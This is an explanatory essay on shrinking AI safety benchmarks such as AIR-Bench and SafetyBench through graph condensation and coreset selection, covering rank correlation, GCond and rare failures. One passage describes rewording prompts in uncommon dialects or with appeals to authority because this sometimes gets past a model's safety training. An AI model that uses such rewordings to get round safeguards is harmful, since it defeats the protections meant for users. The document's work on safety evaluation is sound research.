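# Shrinking AI safety test suites with dataset and graph condensation: what happens to model rankings and rare failures

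## Safety suites, training graphs and two ways to make data smaller

An AI safety test suite is a collection of prompts and tasks that evaluators use to measure how often a language model behaves unsafely, for instance by explaining how to commit a crime. The larger suites hold thousands of test cases, and running them on every new model takes time and money. Researchers who train neural networks on very large datasets have a similar problem. They address it by replacing the training data with a small synthetic substitute, sometimes a thousandth of the original size, from which a network learns almost as much. This technique is called condensation, or distillation. Whether it or a related selection method could shrink a safety suite in the same way depends on what the smaller suite has to preserve.

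### A suite as a table of answers

One test case, or item, is a prompt or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Language models drafted five to ten base prompts per category, and human experts revised them. GPT-4o then rewrote the base prompts, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, because such rewording sometimes gets past a model's safety training. Many items are therefore close variants of one another. A second language model, the judge, grades each answer 0 for detailed help with the risky request, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive reply, and 1 for a refusal. A model's score is the share of items on which it gets a 1, and scores across 22 models ranged from 15% to 89%.

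In *SafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) assembled 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, such as physical health and illegal activities. They adapted some from existing datasets, took about 2,000 from exams, and had ChatGPT generate roughly 3,500 more, which people then checked. Each question has one correct option, so a program can mark the answers without a judge.

Both kinds of suite fit the same format once every answer becomes a 1 (safe) or a 0 (unsafe). Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, do this by counting only the judge's safest grade as a 1, which turns AIR-Bench's half marks into zeros. The result is a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Here is an invented one, with four models and eight items:

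| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |

Each model's score is the average of its row, and sorting the scores gives the ranking A, B, C, D. Every model passes item 1, so it raises all four scores equally and cannot affect the order. Item 4 separates A from the other three models. Only A, the safest model overall, fails item 8.

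Real matrices are much larger and messier. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They dropped items that went unanswered or gave the same result for every model, which left 5,067. A 1 in their matrix means different things in different columns. In most of the benchmarks it means the model refused a harmful request, in OR-Bench-Hard that it answered a harmless request that looks harmful, and in TruthfulQA that it told the truth. A model that refuses everything would score well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones, but a plain average across the table hides this.

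Each cell also holds only one answer, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried each model once per item. They did so at temperature zero, which makes the model pick its most probable next word at each step. If a model misbehaves on some prompt once in a thousand ordinary runs, its cell for that prompt will almost certainly contain a 1.

### What a full pass costs

Spagliardi and colleagues, who studied six suites, estimate that a full pass over modern suites takes on the order of 100,000 responses.

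| Suite | Items | Models in the matrix | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | answer key |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | judge model |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 29 | answer key |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | judge model |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | judge model |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | judge model |

A model that takes all six suites answers 19,902 items, so five models produce about 100,000 responses. The six matrices together contain roughly 950,000 responses.

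The number of items in a suite is a poor guide to what it costs to run, though. SafetyBench is the largest suite in the table and among the cheapest per item. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP in a day for about $100, or a few hundredths of a cent per answer. Free-text answers cost more because they need judging. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for prompts in Bangla, judging 24,318 responses cost $103 of the $117 total.

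Agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are even more expensive to test. *Risky-Bench* (2026) needs about 1,000 task runs per agent, each about 20 turns long, and estimates the cost at 50 to 500 dollars per agent. The top figure looks low, because the paper's own token counts and prices come to about 1,050 dollars for the most expensive agent. Outside safety testing, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, at about 40,000 dollars. Running each task eight times to see how consistently an agent behaves would raise that to 320,000 dollars.

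So the financial case for shrinking a multiple-choice suite is weak, unless someone wants to test every intermediate version of a model during training. The case is much stronger for judged suites, agent suites, and anything that needs repeated runs, but the expensive suites also seem harder to shrink. According to Hugging Face, ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks can run on at least 99% less compute and keep nearly the same ranking of models, whereas the best published reduction for agent benchmarks is between two- and three-and-a-half-fold.

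### Graphs that a network trains on

The one-percent results that prompted this line of thought come from graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Each node in a training graph also has a list of numbers describing it, called its features, and a label, which is the category the network should learn to predict. In the Reddit graph, a common benchmark, each node is a post. Its features summarise the text, its label is the community where it appeared, and an edge joins two posts if the same user commented on both. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Condensation for Graph Neural Networks*, write such a dataset as three tables, with $\mathbf{A}$ for the edges, $\mathbf{X}$ for the features and $\mathbf{Y}$ for the labels.

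A graph neural network predicts the labels by passing information along the edges. In the version that Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, give, each layer of the network updates the vector $h_v$ of node $v$ like this:

$$h_v \leftarrow \sigma\Big(W\Big[h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u}{c_{uv}}\Big]\Big)$$

The node starts with a vector of its own features. The layer divides the vector of each neighbour $u$ in the neighbourhood $N(v)$ by a constant $c_{uv}$ and adds the results to the node's own vector. It then multiplies the sum by the layer's own learned weight matrix $W$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. After one layer, a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two layers it also reflects the neighbours of those neighbours. Training adjusts the weights until the final vectors predict the known labels. A vector that encodes what a network has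 learned about an object is called an embedding. Good embeddings place similar objects close together.

*Position* (2026), a critique of current graph condensation, starts from the problem that training takes more time and memory as a graph gains nodes, edges and features. Jin and colleagues note that researchers often train on the same graph many times, for example to compare network designs. They reduced the Reddit graph's 153,932 training nodes to 154 synthetic ones, and a network trained on the 154 reached 95.3% of the accuracy of one trained on the full graph.

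### Selecting and synthesising

*A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Reduction* (Hashemi, Gong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to make a graph smaller. Sparsification keeps some of the existing nodes or edges and discards the others, coarsening merges groups of similar nodes into super-nodes, and condensation learns a new graph from scratch. For test suites, the important distinction is between selecting real data and synthesising new data. A small selected subset, which may be weighted so that some items count for more than others, is called a coreset when its purpose is to approximate a quantity computed on all the data.

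Hashemi and colleagues note that a reader can trace a selected or merged node back to the original graph, but not a condensed one. For safety items, this loss would be considerable. A selected item keeps its wording, its scoring rule and its column in the response matrix, so an evaluator can immediately check how past models would have ranked on the smaller suite. A synthetic node is a row of numbers that an optimiser has tuned, and it need not correspond to any sentence. To use it as a test, somebody would have to turn it into a prompt, decide what counts as a safe answer, and run the models on it.

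Condensation also has a different purpose from safety testing. It succeeds when a network trained on the small dataset performs about as well as one trained on the large dataset. Evaluators don't train on a safety suite; they use it to learn about a finished model from its answers. Jin and colleagues shrank only the training data, so the 95.3% on Reddit is an accuracy on real test nodes. Their result is good evidence that a lot of training data is redundant, but it leaves open whether a test can shrink in the same way.

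### Graphs of similar prompts

The word "graph" turns up in work on smaller test suites too, with another meaning. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, run each prompt of a benchmark through an embedding model and get one vector per prompt. They then join two prompts with an edge whenever the distance between their vectors is at most some threshold $\theta$:

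$$d(e_i, e_j) \le \theta$$

The threshold is a percentile of all pairwise distances. At the 20th percentile, roughly the closest fifth of pairs get an edge, and at the 95th almost every pair does. The method then picks the largest set of prompts it can find in which no two share an edge, so the chosen prompts are all at least the threshold distance apart.

No network trains on a proximity graph. The edges in the Reddit graph record something users did, and the neural network needs them to make its predictions. The edges between prompts record similarity as measured by an embedding model, and they are used only to help decide which prompts to drop. The method keeps a subset of the real prompts and creates no synthetic ones. It doesn't use the response matrix to choose them. Kjorvezir and colleagues look at models' answers only afterwards, to see how well the ranking on the chosen prompts agrees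 with the ranking on all of them.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose an evaluator halves the invented suite. Two possible halves give these scores:

| Model | All eight items | Items 2, 3, 4, 7 | Items 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Items 2, 3, 4 and 7 keep the order A, B, C, D, while items 2, 4, 5 and 6 swap B and C. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings.

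Spearman's rho starts from the difference $d_i$ between a model's rank in one list and its rank in the other. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the swapped ranking, B and C each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and only the pair B and C changes order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

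Because rho squares the differences in rank, one large jump lowers it more than several small shifts. If D moved from last place to first, three pairs would disagree, giving $\tau = 0$ and $\rho = -0.2$. If A, B and C instead reversed their order and D stayed last, three pairs would still disagree and tau would still be 0, but rho would be 0.2. Neither number means much when the models are nearly tied. On item 1 alone, all four models score the same, so rho is undefined. Near-ties also occur in practice. Spagliardi and colleagues report that 67 of 77 models score above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team suite.

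The correlation can also be high when many models are ranked wrongly. If ten models swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model has the wrong rank, yet rho is still 0.94 and tau is 0.78. Studies of reduced suites usually report rho and often treat 0.9 as a good result. Strict order preservation, where any two models are in the same order on both suites, requires a correlation of exactly 1.

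### Three questions for a reduced suite

Everything so far uses the full suite as the standard of comparison. That standard is limited because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, reproducing a benchmark with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in use. Within that limit, any reduced suite should be tested on three questions, and a suite that does well on one may still do poorly on the others.

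The four scores are off by 0.16 on average on items 2, 4, 5 and 6, and by 0.22 on items 2, 3, 4 and 7, so the first of these halves approximates the score better.

The half with the larger score errors ranks all four models correctly, while the half with the smaller errors swaps B and C. A laboratory checking whether a model meets a fixed threshold cares about the score, but a buyer choosing between two models cares about the order.

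Neither half reveals rare failures, meaning unsafe behaviour that a model shows on very few items or in very few repeated runs. Both halves leave out item 8, and both give A a perfect score. A method that selects items which agree with the overall ranking is likely to drop item 8 even without an unlucky draw, because the safest model comes last on that item.

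## How a training graph is condensed to one percent of its size

Researchers condense a dataset by treating the features of the small dataset as adjustable numbers, like the weights of a network, and tuning them until a network trained on the small dataset performs well on the real data. Both halves of the invented suite, by contrast, contained only items that already existed.

### The two-level problem

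Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the original training data and $\mathcal{S}$ for the synthetic data. The loss $L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ predicts the labels in $\mathcal{T}$, and $L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta)$ does the same for $\mathcal{S}$. In this notation, the aim that Jin and colleagues set themselves is

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{\mathcal{S}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta).$$

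The part after "where" is ordinary training, which minimizes the weights' loss on the synthetic data. The first part chooses $\mathcal{S}$ so that the trained weights also have a low loss on the real data. The formula doesn't require the two losses to be similar.

Solving this directly takes a lot of computation. To find out how a small change to one synthetic node affects the result, an optimiser has to train a network on $\mathcal{S}$, measure its loss on $\mathcal{T}$, and trace the effect back through every training step, then repeat all this for the next change. The synthetic data may also overfit to one set of starting weights and work badly for others, so Jin and colleagues average the objective over random starting weights $\theta_0$.

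### From matching losses to matching gradients

Gradient matching, which Jin and colleagues adapted from work on images, reaches an easier problem through four approximations.

The first is to match weights instead of losses. If a network training on $\mathcal{S}$ passes through the same weights as one training on $\mathcal{T}$, both networks end up with the same loss on the real data. Matching weights is stricter than necessary, since very different weights can give equally good predictions.

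The second is to assume that training consists of plain gradient-descent steps of size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

If two networks start a gradient descent step with the same weights and the same gradients, they end it with the same weights, so it is enough to match the gradients.

In practice the two networks drift apart after the first step. The third approximation assumes that they stay close, and computes both gradients at the weights of the network that is training on $\mathcal{S}$. The objective becomes

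$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_t), \nabla L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $D$ is a distance. No second network has to train on the real data, but every comparison still needs a gradient from that data.

The fourth approximation is the choice of $D$. For each column of each layer's gradient matrix, Jin and colleagues use one minus the cosine of the angle between the real and synthetic columns. This compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths.

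In *Two Trades are not Baffled*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the problems these shortcuts cause. Any gradient mismatch at one step gives the network slightly wrong weights, which make its next gradient wrong too, so the errors accumulate over training. Their remedy is to add the ordinary distance between the gradients to the cosine term. Using the ordinary distance alone sometimes left the synthetic graph worse than it was at the start. They report matching full-graph accuracy on three common graphs, but their figures are the highest test results, which overstate the method's accuracy.

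### Seven points replaced by two

A model with a single weight shows what gradient matching achieves and what it leaves open. The model predicts $\theta x$ from $x$, and the real data are seven invented points:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

With the average squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta) = 2\big(\theta \cdot \overline{x^2} - \overline{xy}\big) = 2(20\theta - 40),$$

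where a bar means an average over the data. The seven points enter only through two averages, 20 and 40, so any other dataset with the same two averages has the same gradient at every value of $\theta$.

The points (2, 100) and (−6, 20) form such a dataset. Their average $x^2$ is (4 + 36)/2 = 20, and their average $xy$ is (200 − 120)/2 = 40. From any starting value, training on these two points follows exactly the same path as training on the seven and ends at $\theta = 2$.

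The two synthetic points look nothing like the real data. No real $x$ is negative, and the largest real $y$ is 15. At $\theta = 2$ the average loss is about 1.4 on the real points and 5,120 on the synthetic ones. Because the gradients agree everywhere, the gap between the two losses is the same at every $\theta$. The synthetic loss therefore ranks any two values of $\theta$ correctly, but it is far too high to serve as an estimate of the real loss.

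Even the correct order depends on keeping the same kind of model. Suppose we add an intercept, so the model predicts $\theta x + c$. The best fit to the seven real points is still $y = 2x$, with $c = 0$. The best fit to the two synthetic points is $y = 10x + 80$, which predicts 120 at $x = 4$, where the real value is 9.

A single synthetic point, at about (4.47, 8.94), would also have matched the gradient. With two points, many different pairs match it, and the objective does not require them to look like natural data. The gradient of a neural network does not reduce to two averages, so real condensed datasets match it only approximately, and only near the weights that the optimiser visited. These datasets look just as odd as the synthetic points. By Jin and colleagues' measure, 78% of edges in the original Reddit graph join posts from the same community, compared with 4% in their condensed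 version, where almost every node connects only to a few central ones.

### How GCond builds a graph

Jin and colleagues call their method GCond. Edges are the main difficulty that images do not have. If every possible edge among $N'$ synthetic nodes had its own adjustable number, there would be about $N'^2$ of them to tune. GCond computes the edges from the features instead:

$$A'_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{MLP}([x'_i; x'_j]) + \text{MLP}([x'_j; x'_i])}{2}\right)$$

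The MLP is a small neural network that takes the features of two nodes and returns a number. Averaging its output over both orders of the two nodes makes the edge the same in each direction, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The MLP's size does not depend on the number of nodes.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fix the labels of the synthetic nodes in the same proportions as in the original, and give each node the features of a random real node from its class.
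2. Draw random starting weights for a graph neural network.
3. For each class, compute one gradient from a batch of real nodes with some of their neighbours, and another from synthetic nodes of that class with all of theirs.
4. Add up the distances between the gradients over all classes, and use the sum to adjust either the MLP or the synthetic features, alternating between the two.
5. Train the network for a few steps on the current synthetic graph and return to step 3. Start again from step 2 with new weights after a set number of rounds.
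6. When the optimisation ends, delete edges with very small weights.

Matching gradients one class at a time is easier, but it assumes that every node belongs to exactly one class. In *Extending Graph Condensation to Multi-Label Datasets*, Zhang, Bao and Ma (2024) had to change the starting nodes and the loss function for graphs where a node can have several labels. A safety prompt that falls under several risk categories would raise the same problem.

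Jin and colleagues also tested GCond-X, a version without edges, which came close to the full method in 11 of 15 comparisons. Training edges matter little on Reddit, because a network that trained on the original posts without edges, and used edges only at test time, reached 92.5%, compared with 93.9% when it also trained with edges. Much of the Reddit result therefore reflects redundancy among the posts rather than their connections.

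### Other quantities to match

GCond is slow because it trains a network inside the loop that adjusts the data. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Condensing Graphs via One-Step Gradient Matching*, removed the inner training. Their method, DosCond, compares gradients only at repeatedly drawn random weights, a shortcut they support with a bound for a simplified network. They designed it for datasets of many small graphs, and it learns the probability that each possible edge exists. It cut one such dataset by 90% while keeping up to 98% of the original performance, and was 15 times faster than multi-step matching in one test. *HERALD* (2026), another condensation paper, puts the speed-up at 15 to 40 times.

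Distribution matching avoids gradients altogether. It passes real and synthetic nodes through the same network and compares their average embeddings, class by class. In Liu, Qiu and Huang (2024), in *GCondenser*, a benchmark of condensation methods, the objective is

$$\sum_{c} \big\| \text{mean}(E_c) - \text{mean}(E'_c) \big\|^2,$$

where $E_c$ and $E'_c$ are the embeddings of the real and synthetic nodes of class $c$. This is cheaper per step, and it has a close relative among selection methods. Herding picks real nodes, one after another, so that their average embedding stays close to the average of the whole class. Both approaches aim at the same averages, but herding can only use nodes that exist.

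Trajectory matching goes back to the weights themselves. Researchers first train many "expert" networks on the full data and save their weights along the way. A student network then starts from one of these saved points, trains on $\mathcal{S}$ for $N$ steps, and should arrive where the expert was after $M$ steps:

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \big\| \hat{\theta}_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ are the student's weights and $\theta^*$ the expert's. Because the comparison covers a stretch of training, it penalizes $\mathcal{S}$ for errors that build up over several steps. Training and storing the experts uses the most resources. Liu and colleagues trained 200 of them per graph, which took 33 minutes for the small citation graph Cora and 47 hours for a graph of 2.4 million products. Storing the weights took between 3 and 72 gigabytes.

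Kernel methods keep the original two-level objective and replace the network. Kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a real node from its similarity to each synthetic node, and its best fit has an exact formula, so no inner training is necessary. Gong, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *GC4NC*, another benchmark, give the loss as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\| y_{\mathcal{T}} - K_{\mathcal{TS}}(K_{\mathcal{SS}} + \epsilon I)^{-1} y_{\mathcal{S}} \big\|^2.$$

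The matrix $K_{\mathcal{TS}}$ holds the similarities between real and synthetic nodes, $K_{\mathcal{SS}}$ holds those among the synthetic nodes, and the vectors $y$ hold the labels. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the inversion stable. The similarities come from a formula that imitates a very wide graph neural network. Computing them takes a lot of memory. Both Gong and colleagues and *An Efficient and Scalable Graph Condensation with Structure-Preserving* (2026) report that the method GC-SNTK ran out of memory on the Reddit dataset.

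### The first results

Researchers judge all these methods as Jin and colleagues judged their Reddit graph, by a newly trained network's accuracy on real test nodes rather than its score on $\mathcal{S}$. On some graphs, including Cora, the network takes the whole original graph as input during the test. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) describes the same standard for images, using a held-out set of real pictures.

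Jin and colleagues compared GCond with simpler ways of choosing real nodes. Besides random choice and herding, they used k-center, which picks nodes so that no other node is far from the nearest pick. These are some of their test accuracies, in percent:

| Graph | Synthetic nodes | Ratio | Random | Herding | K-center | GCond | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70 | 2.6% | 72.8 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
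| Flickr | 446 | 1% | 44.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 454 | 0.25% | 57.3 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 71.4 |
| Reddit | 153 | 0.1% | 58.0 | 62.7 | 53.0 | 89.6 | 93.9 |

The gain is by far the largest on Reddit. On Flickr, the only graph here condensed to exactly one percent, training on GCond's condensed graph gives almost the same accuracy as training on the full graph, but training on randomly chosen nodes also reaches 94% of the full-graph accuracy. On Ogbn-arxiv, a graph of research papers in 40 subject classes, GCond's accuracy is clearly below that of the full graph.

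The ratios also count nodes whose labels are not used in training. Cora has 2,708 nodes, but *Position* points out that training typically uses the labels of only 140. The 70 synthetic nodes are therefore about a fortieth of the whole graph but half the number of labelled nodes. At Jin and colleagues' largest setting for Cora, 5.2%, the small graph has 140 nodes, as many as there are labels. Random choice, herding and k-center then score within 0.1 points of each other, as would be expected if all three have to select every labelled node.

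The node count of a condensed graph can also be a poor measure of its file size. *Position* measured condensed versions of Ogbn-arxiv that all counted as 1%, and their files ranged from 644 kilobytes to 3.66 megabytes. The GCond file was about 4% of the size of the original.

### Benchmarks with common rules

Early papers differed in how they chose the final condensed graph, and some chose it by its test results. Gong and colleagues reran the main methods under one procedure that uses separate validation data. These are their accuracies at the largest size they report for three graphs:

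| What the method does | Flickr, 1% | Ogbn-arxiv, 0.5% | Reddit, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 44.7 | 60.2 | 58.4 |
| Herding | 45.1 | 57.7 | 73.5 |
| K-center | 43.5 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Average of each class | 37.7 | 59.9 | 88.3 |
| Gradient matching (GCond) | 47.0 | 64.2 | 90.4 |
| One-step matching (DosCond) | 45.8 | 61.1 | 88.8 |
| Distribution matching (GCDM-X) | 45.9 | 60.7 | 89.1 |
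| Trajectory matching (SFGC) | 46.6 | 67.0 | 90.7 |
| Kernel method (GC-SNTK) | 31.1 | 54.7 | out of memory |
| Full graph | 47.4 | 71.4 | 94.4 |

The most surprising row is the class average, which merges all training nodes of a class into a single node with their average features and involves no optimisation. On Reddit it gets within about two points of GCond, and at the smallest size, 0.05%, it beats GCond by 88.2% to 85.4%. On Flickr, however, it does worse than random nodes. High accuracy at an extreme ratio can therefore result from classes being easy to tell apart by their averages, so it is weak evidence that a method preserves finer detail.

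Size also affects how much synthetic data improves on randomly chosen nodes. Liu and colleagues tested a reduced Reddit graph of 1,539 nodes, which they label 0.2% but which is one percent of the 153,932 training nodes. At that size, random nodes reached 87.1%, GCond 91.4% and the best distribution-matching method 92.7%, compared with 94.2% for the full graph. Synthetic data's advantage was about five points, down from around 30 at a tenth of a percent.

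Average accuracy doesn't show what happens to small classes. Liu and colleagues condensed Ogbn-arxiv to 90 nodes and usually got better results when they kept the original class proportions than when they gave each of the 40 classes an equal share. Keeping the proportions mainly protects the large classes. Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by looking for anomalous nodes in a Yelp graph. They measured average precision, which is high when anomalous nodes are ranked above the others. At 0.2% of the training nodes, random selection scored 19.5, GCond 18.4 and trajectory matching 22.4, compared with 22.5 for the full graph. Condensation can therefore keep the signal of an unusual class, but GCond lost it despite doing so well on average accuracy.

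### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results conflict on how much synthesis improves on coreset selection. *An Efficient and Scalable Graph Condensation with Structure-Preserving* finds that coresets do worse than condensed graphs, and that the gap grows as the condensation ratio falls. *Decoupling and Damping* (2025) reports that two condensation methods, SGDD and MSGC, failed to beat basic coresets on Goodreads-NC, although its own method did well there. Both papers introduce new condensation methods, so their comparisons may favor condensation.

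Training on carefully selected real nodes can also work nearly as well as training on the full graph. *HGC-Herd* (2025) applies herding to graphs with several types of node. With 1.2% of the data, it reached 91.9% on the ACM graph, compared with 93.1% for the full graph. On the harder Freebase graph, it reached 57.2%, compared with 63.7%.

*Position* reports the most critical numbers. On Flickr at 1%, GCond reached 39.9% with a standard graph network, while random nodes reached 44.2%. Results were far worse when the final network differed in type from the one used during condensation. GCond's version of Cora at 0.5% gave 77.3% with the standard network but 13.2% with a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Random nodes gave 41.4% with that second network. This is the intercept problem from the seven-point example on a larger scale.

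Gong and colleagues, who tuned the settings of each network type, saw no large loss in most such transfers, though the attention-based network did much worse than the others on graphs from some methods, including DosCond. The failure is therefore real, but its size depends on the method and the tuning. Bonsai, the best performer in *Position*, selects representative pieces of the real graph without using gradients. It comes from the same researchers as the critique. On a graph with hundreds of millions of nodes, it was the only one of the more elaborate methods tested that finished within the time and memory limits. It scored 52.3% at the smallest size, against 34.4% for random nodes.

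Work on images has raised similar doubts. Many recent image studies use soft labels, which are the probabilities that a "teacher" network trained on the full dataset assigns to every class for each image. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) reports that with such labels, even carefully chosen coresets fail to beat random images convincingly. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that, on four image datasets, random images with soft labels outperformed every method in the family it examined. A network trained on the small set seems to learn much of what it knows from the teacher's labels rather than from the images. With ordinary labels, Dey and colleagues found that only one of the distillation methods they tested, RDED, reliably beat random images on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and that it could still fall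 behind strong coresets.

### The price of choosing

Most of these comparisons leave out the computation needed to make the small dataset. *Position* argues that gradient matching cannot save computation on a single training run, because it already includes training on the full data. Condensing the graph saves computation only if people reuse the result many times.

Selection also takes time. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested and timed 11 selection methods on four image datasets. On two of the datasets, they compared the best result each method could achieve within each of eight time budgets. Some form of random sampling or a shorter run on the full data gave the best result in all 16 cases. Nearly all the selection time went into scanning the whole dataset, so choosing a smaller subset hardly reduced it.

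This objection carries less weight for a test suite, because an evaluator would run the selection once and then test every model on the smaller suite. A second result from the same study is more worrying because it concerns which examples the methods selected. One method, EL2N, keeps the examples that a network gets most wrong early in training. A network reached 15% accuracy when trained on the 5% of the image dataset CIFAR-10 that EL2N selected, compared with 55.5% for the worst of 30 random subsets of the same size.

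## What has been proved about condensed sets, and whether it applies to tests

Experiments can only show that a condensed set works for the networks tested, but a theorem could also cover untested ones. This would be valuable for a safety suite, because most of the models a reduced suite will score don't exist yet when an evaluator builds it. Researchers have proved several theorems about condensed sets and coresets, but assumptions that are easily met for training data often fail for a test suite.

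### How small a distilled set can be

Some condensation methods replace the network with kernel ridge regression, which predicts labels from similarities. A penalty $\lambda$ keeps the fitted function smooth. Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, gave the first proof that small distilled sets exist for this method. The size depends on the effective degrees of freedom of the data,

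$$d_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i + n\lambda},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the $n$ original points. Each eigenvalue measures how much the points vary in one direction. A direction with $\sigma_i$ far above $n\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds almost nothing, so $d_\lambda$ roughly counts the directions that matter. About $d_\lambda \log d_\lambda$ synthetic points are enough. On the original points, predictions based on them differ from those of the full fit by at most $8\lambda$ in average squared difference.

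This size depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If they fall exponentially, it grows like $\log n \cdot \log\log n$. In the least favourable case that Maalouf and colleagues list, it grows like $\sqrt{n}\log n$. For 100,000 points, these formulas give about 28 and 3,600, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify.

The theorem requires a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, bounded labels, a penalty small enough not to flatten the fit, and a fitted function with a norm of at most 1. The norm measures how sharply a function varies. Safety scores between 0 and 1 are bounded, and an evaluator can choose a suitable kernel and penalty. The norm is harder to control, because a model may refuse one prompt and comply with a near-copy of it.

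A more basic obstacle is that the theorem concerns a single set of labels, which in a test suite would be one model's answers. The proof allows any synthetic inputs and solves a system of linear equations for the synthetic labels, so everything the small set preserves is in those labels. Solving the equations requires the labels of all the original points. An evaluator would therefore need a model's answers to the whole suite to build its smaller replacement, and would have to repeat this for each new model.

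The $8\lambda$ bound applies to a prediction function that combines similarities to the synthetic points, using coefficients computed from the full data. Ordinary fitting on the small set may not produce the same function, so the bound may not apply to the result.

Chen, Huang and Weng (2024), in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved that one synthetic point per class is necessary and sufficient to recover the trained weights exactly, for linear ridge regression and for networks whose features can take any value. For CIFAR-100, this means 100 points instead of 50,000 training images. Their method trains on all the data first, then solves for inputs that produce the same weights. With more than one point per class there are many solutions, including some built from random noise. In other networks, there may be no input that produces a required feature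 vector, and one point per class is then generally too few.

Later theory covers more realistic training. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) studies networks that learn non-linear tasks by gradient descent, but it still measures success by the error of a network trained on the distilled data.

### Coresets and the word "every"

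Coreset theory starts from a definition that looks much more useful for tests. Tukan, Maalouf and Osadchy (2023), in *Dataset Distillation Meets Provable Subset Selection*, define an $\varepsilon$-coreset as a subset $S$ of the data $P$, with weights $v$, such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,F(x) \;\le\; \sum_{q \in S} v(q)\, f(q,x) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,F(x) \quad \text{for every query } x,$$

where $f(p,x)$ is the loss of query $x$ on point $p$, and $F(x)$ is the total loss of $x$ on the full data, with each point counted at its original weight. For a suite, the query can be a finished model, with $f(p,x) = 1$ if model $x$ fails item $p$ and 0 otherwise. A coreset would then estimate every model's number of failures to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, without any training or gradients.

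Unfortunately, requiring the guarantee to hold for every query is too strict for safety suites. The standard way to build a coreset is to sample points according to their sensitivity, which is the largest share of the total loss that a point can account for under any query. The required sample grows with the sum of the sensitivities. In the invented suite of eight items, model A fails only item 8, so that item accounts for all of A's failures and has a sensitivity of 1. A subset without item 8 would give A a failure rate of zero, a relative error of 100%. If every item in a suite could be some model's only failure, a coreset would have to contain them all.

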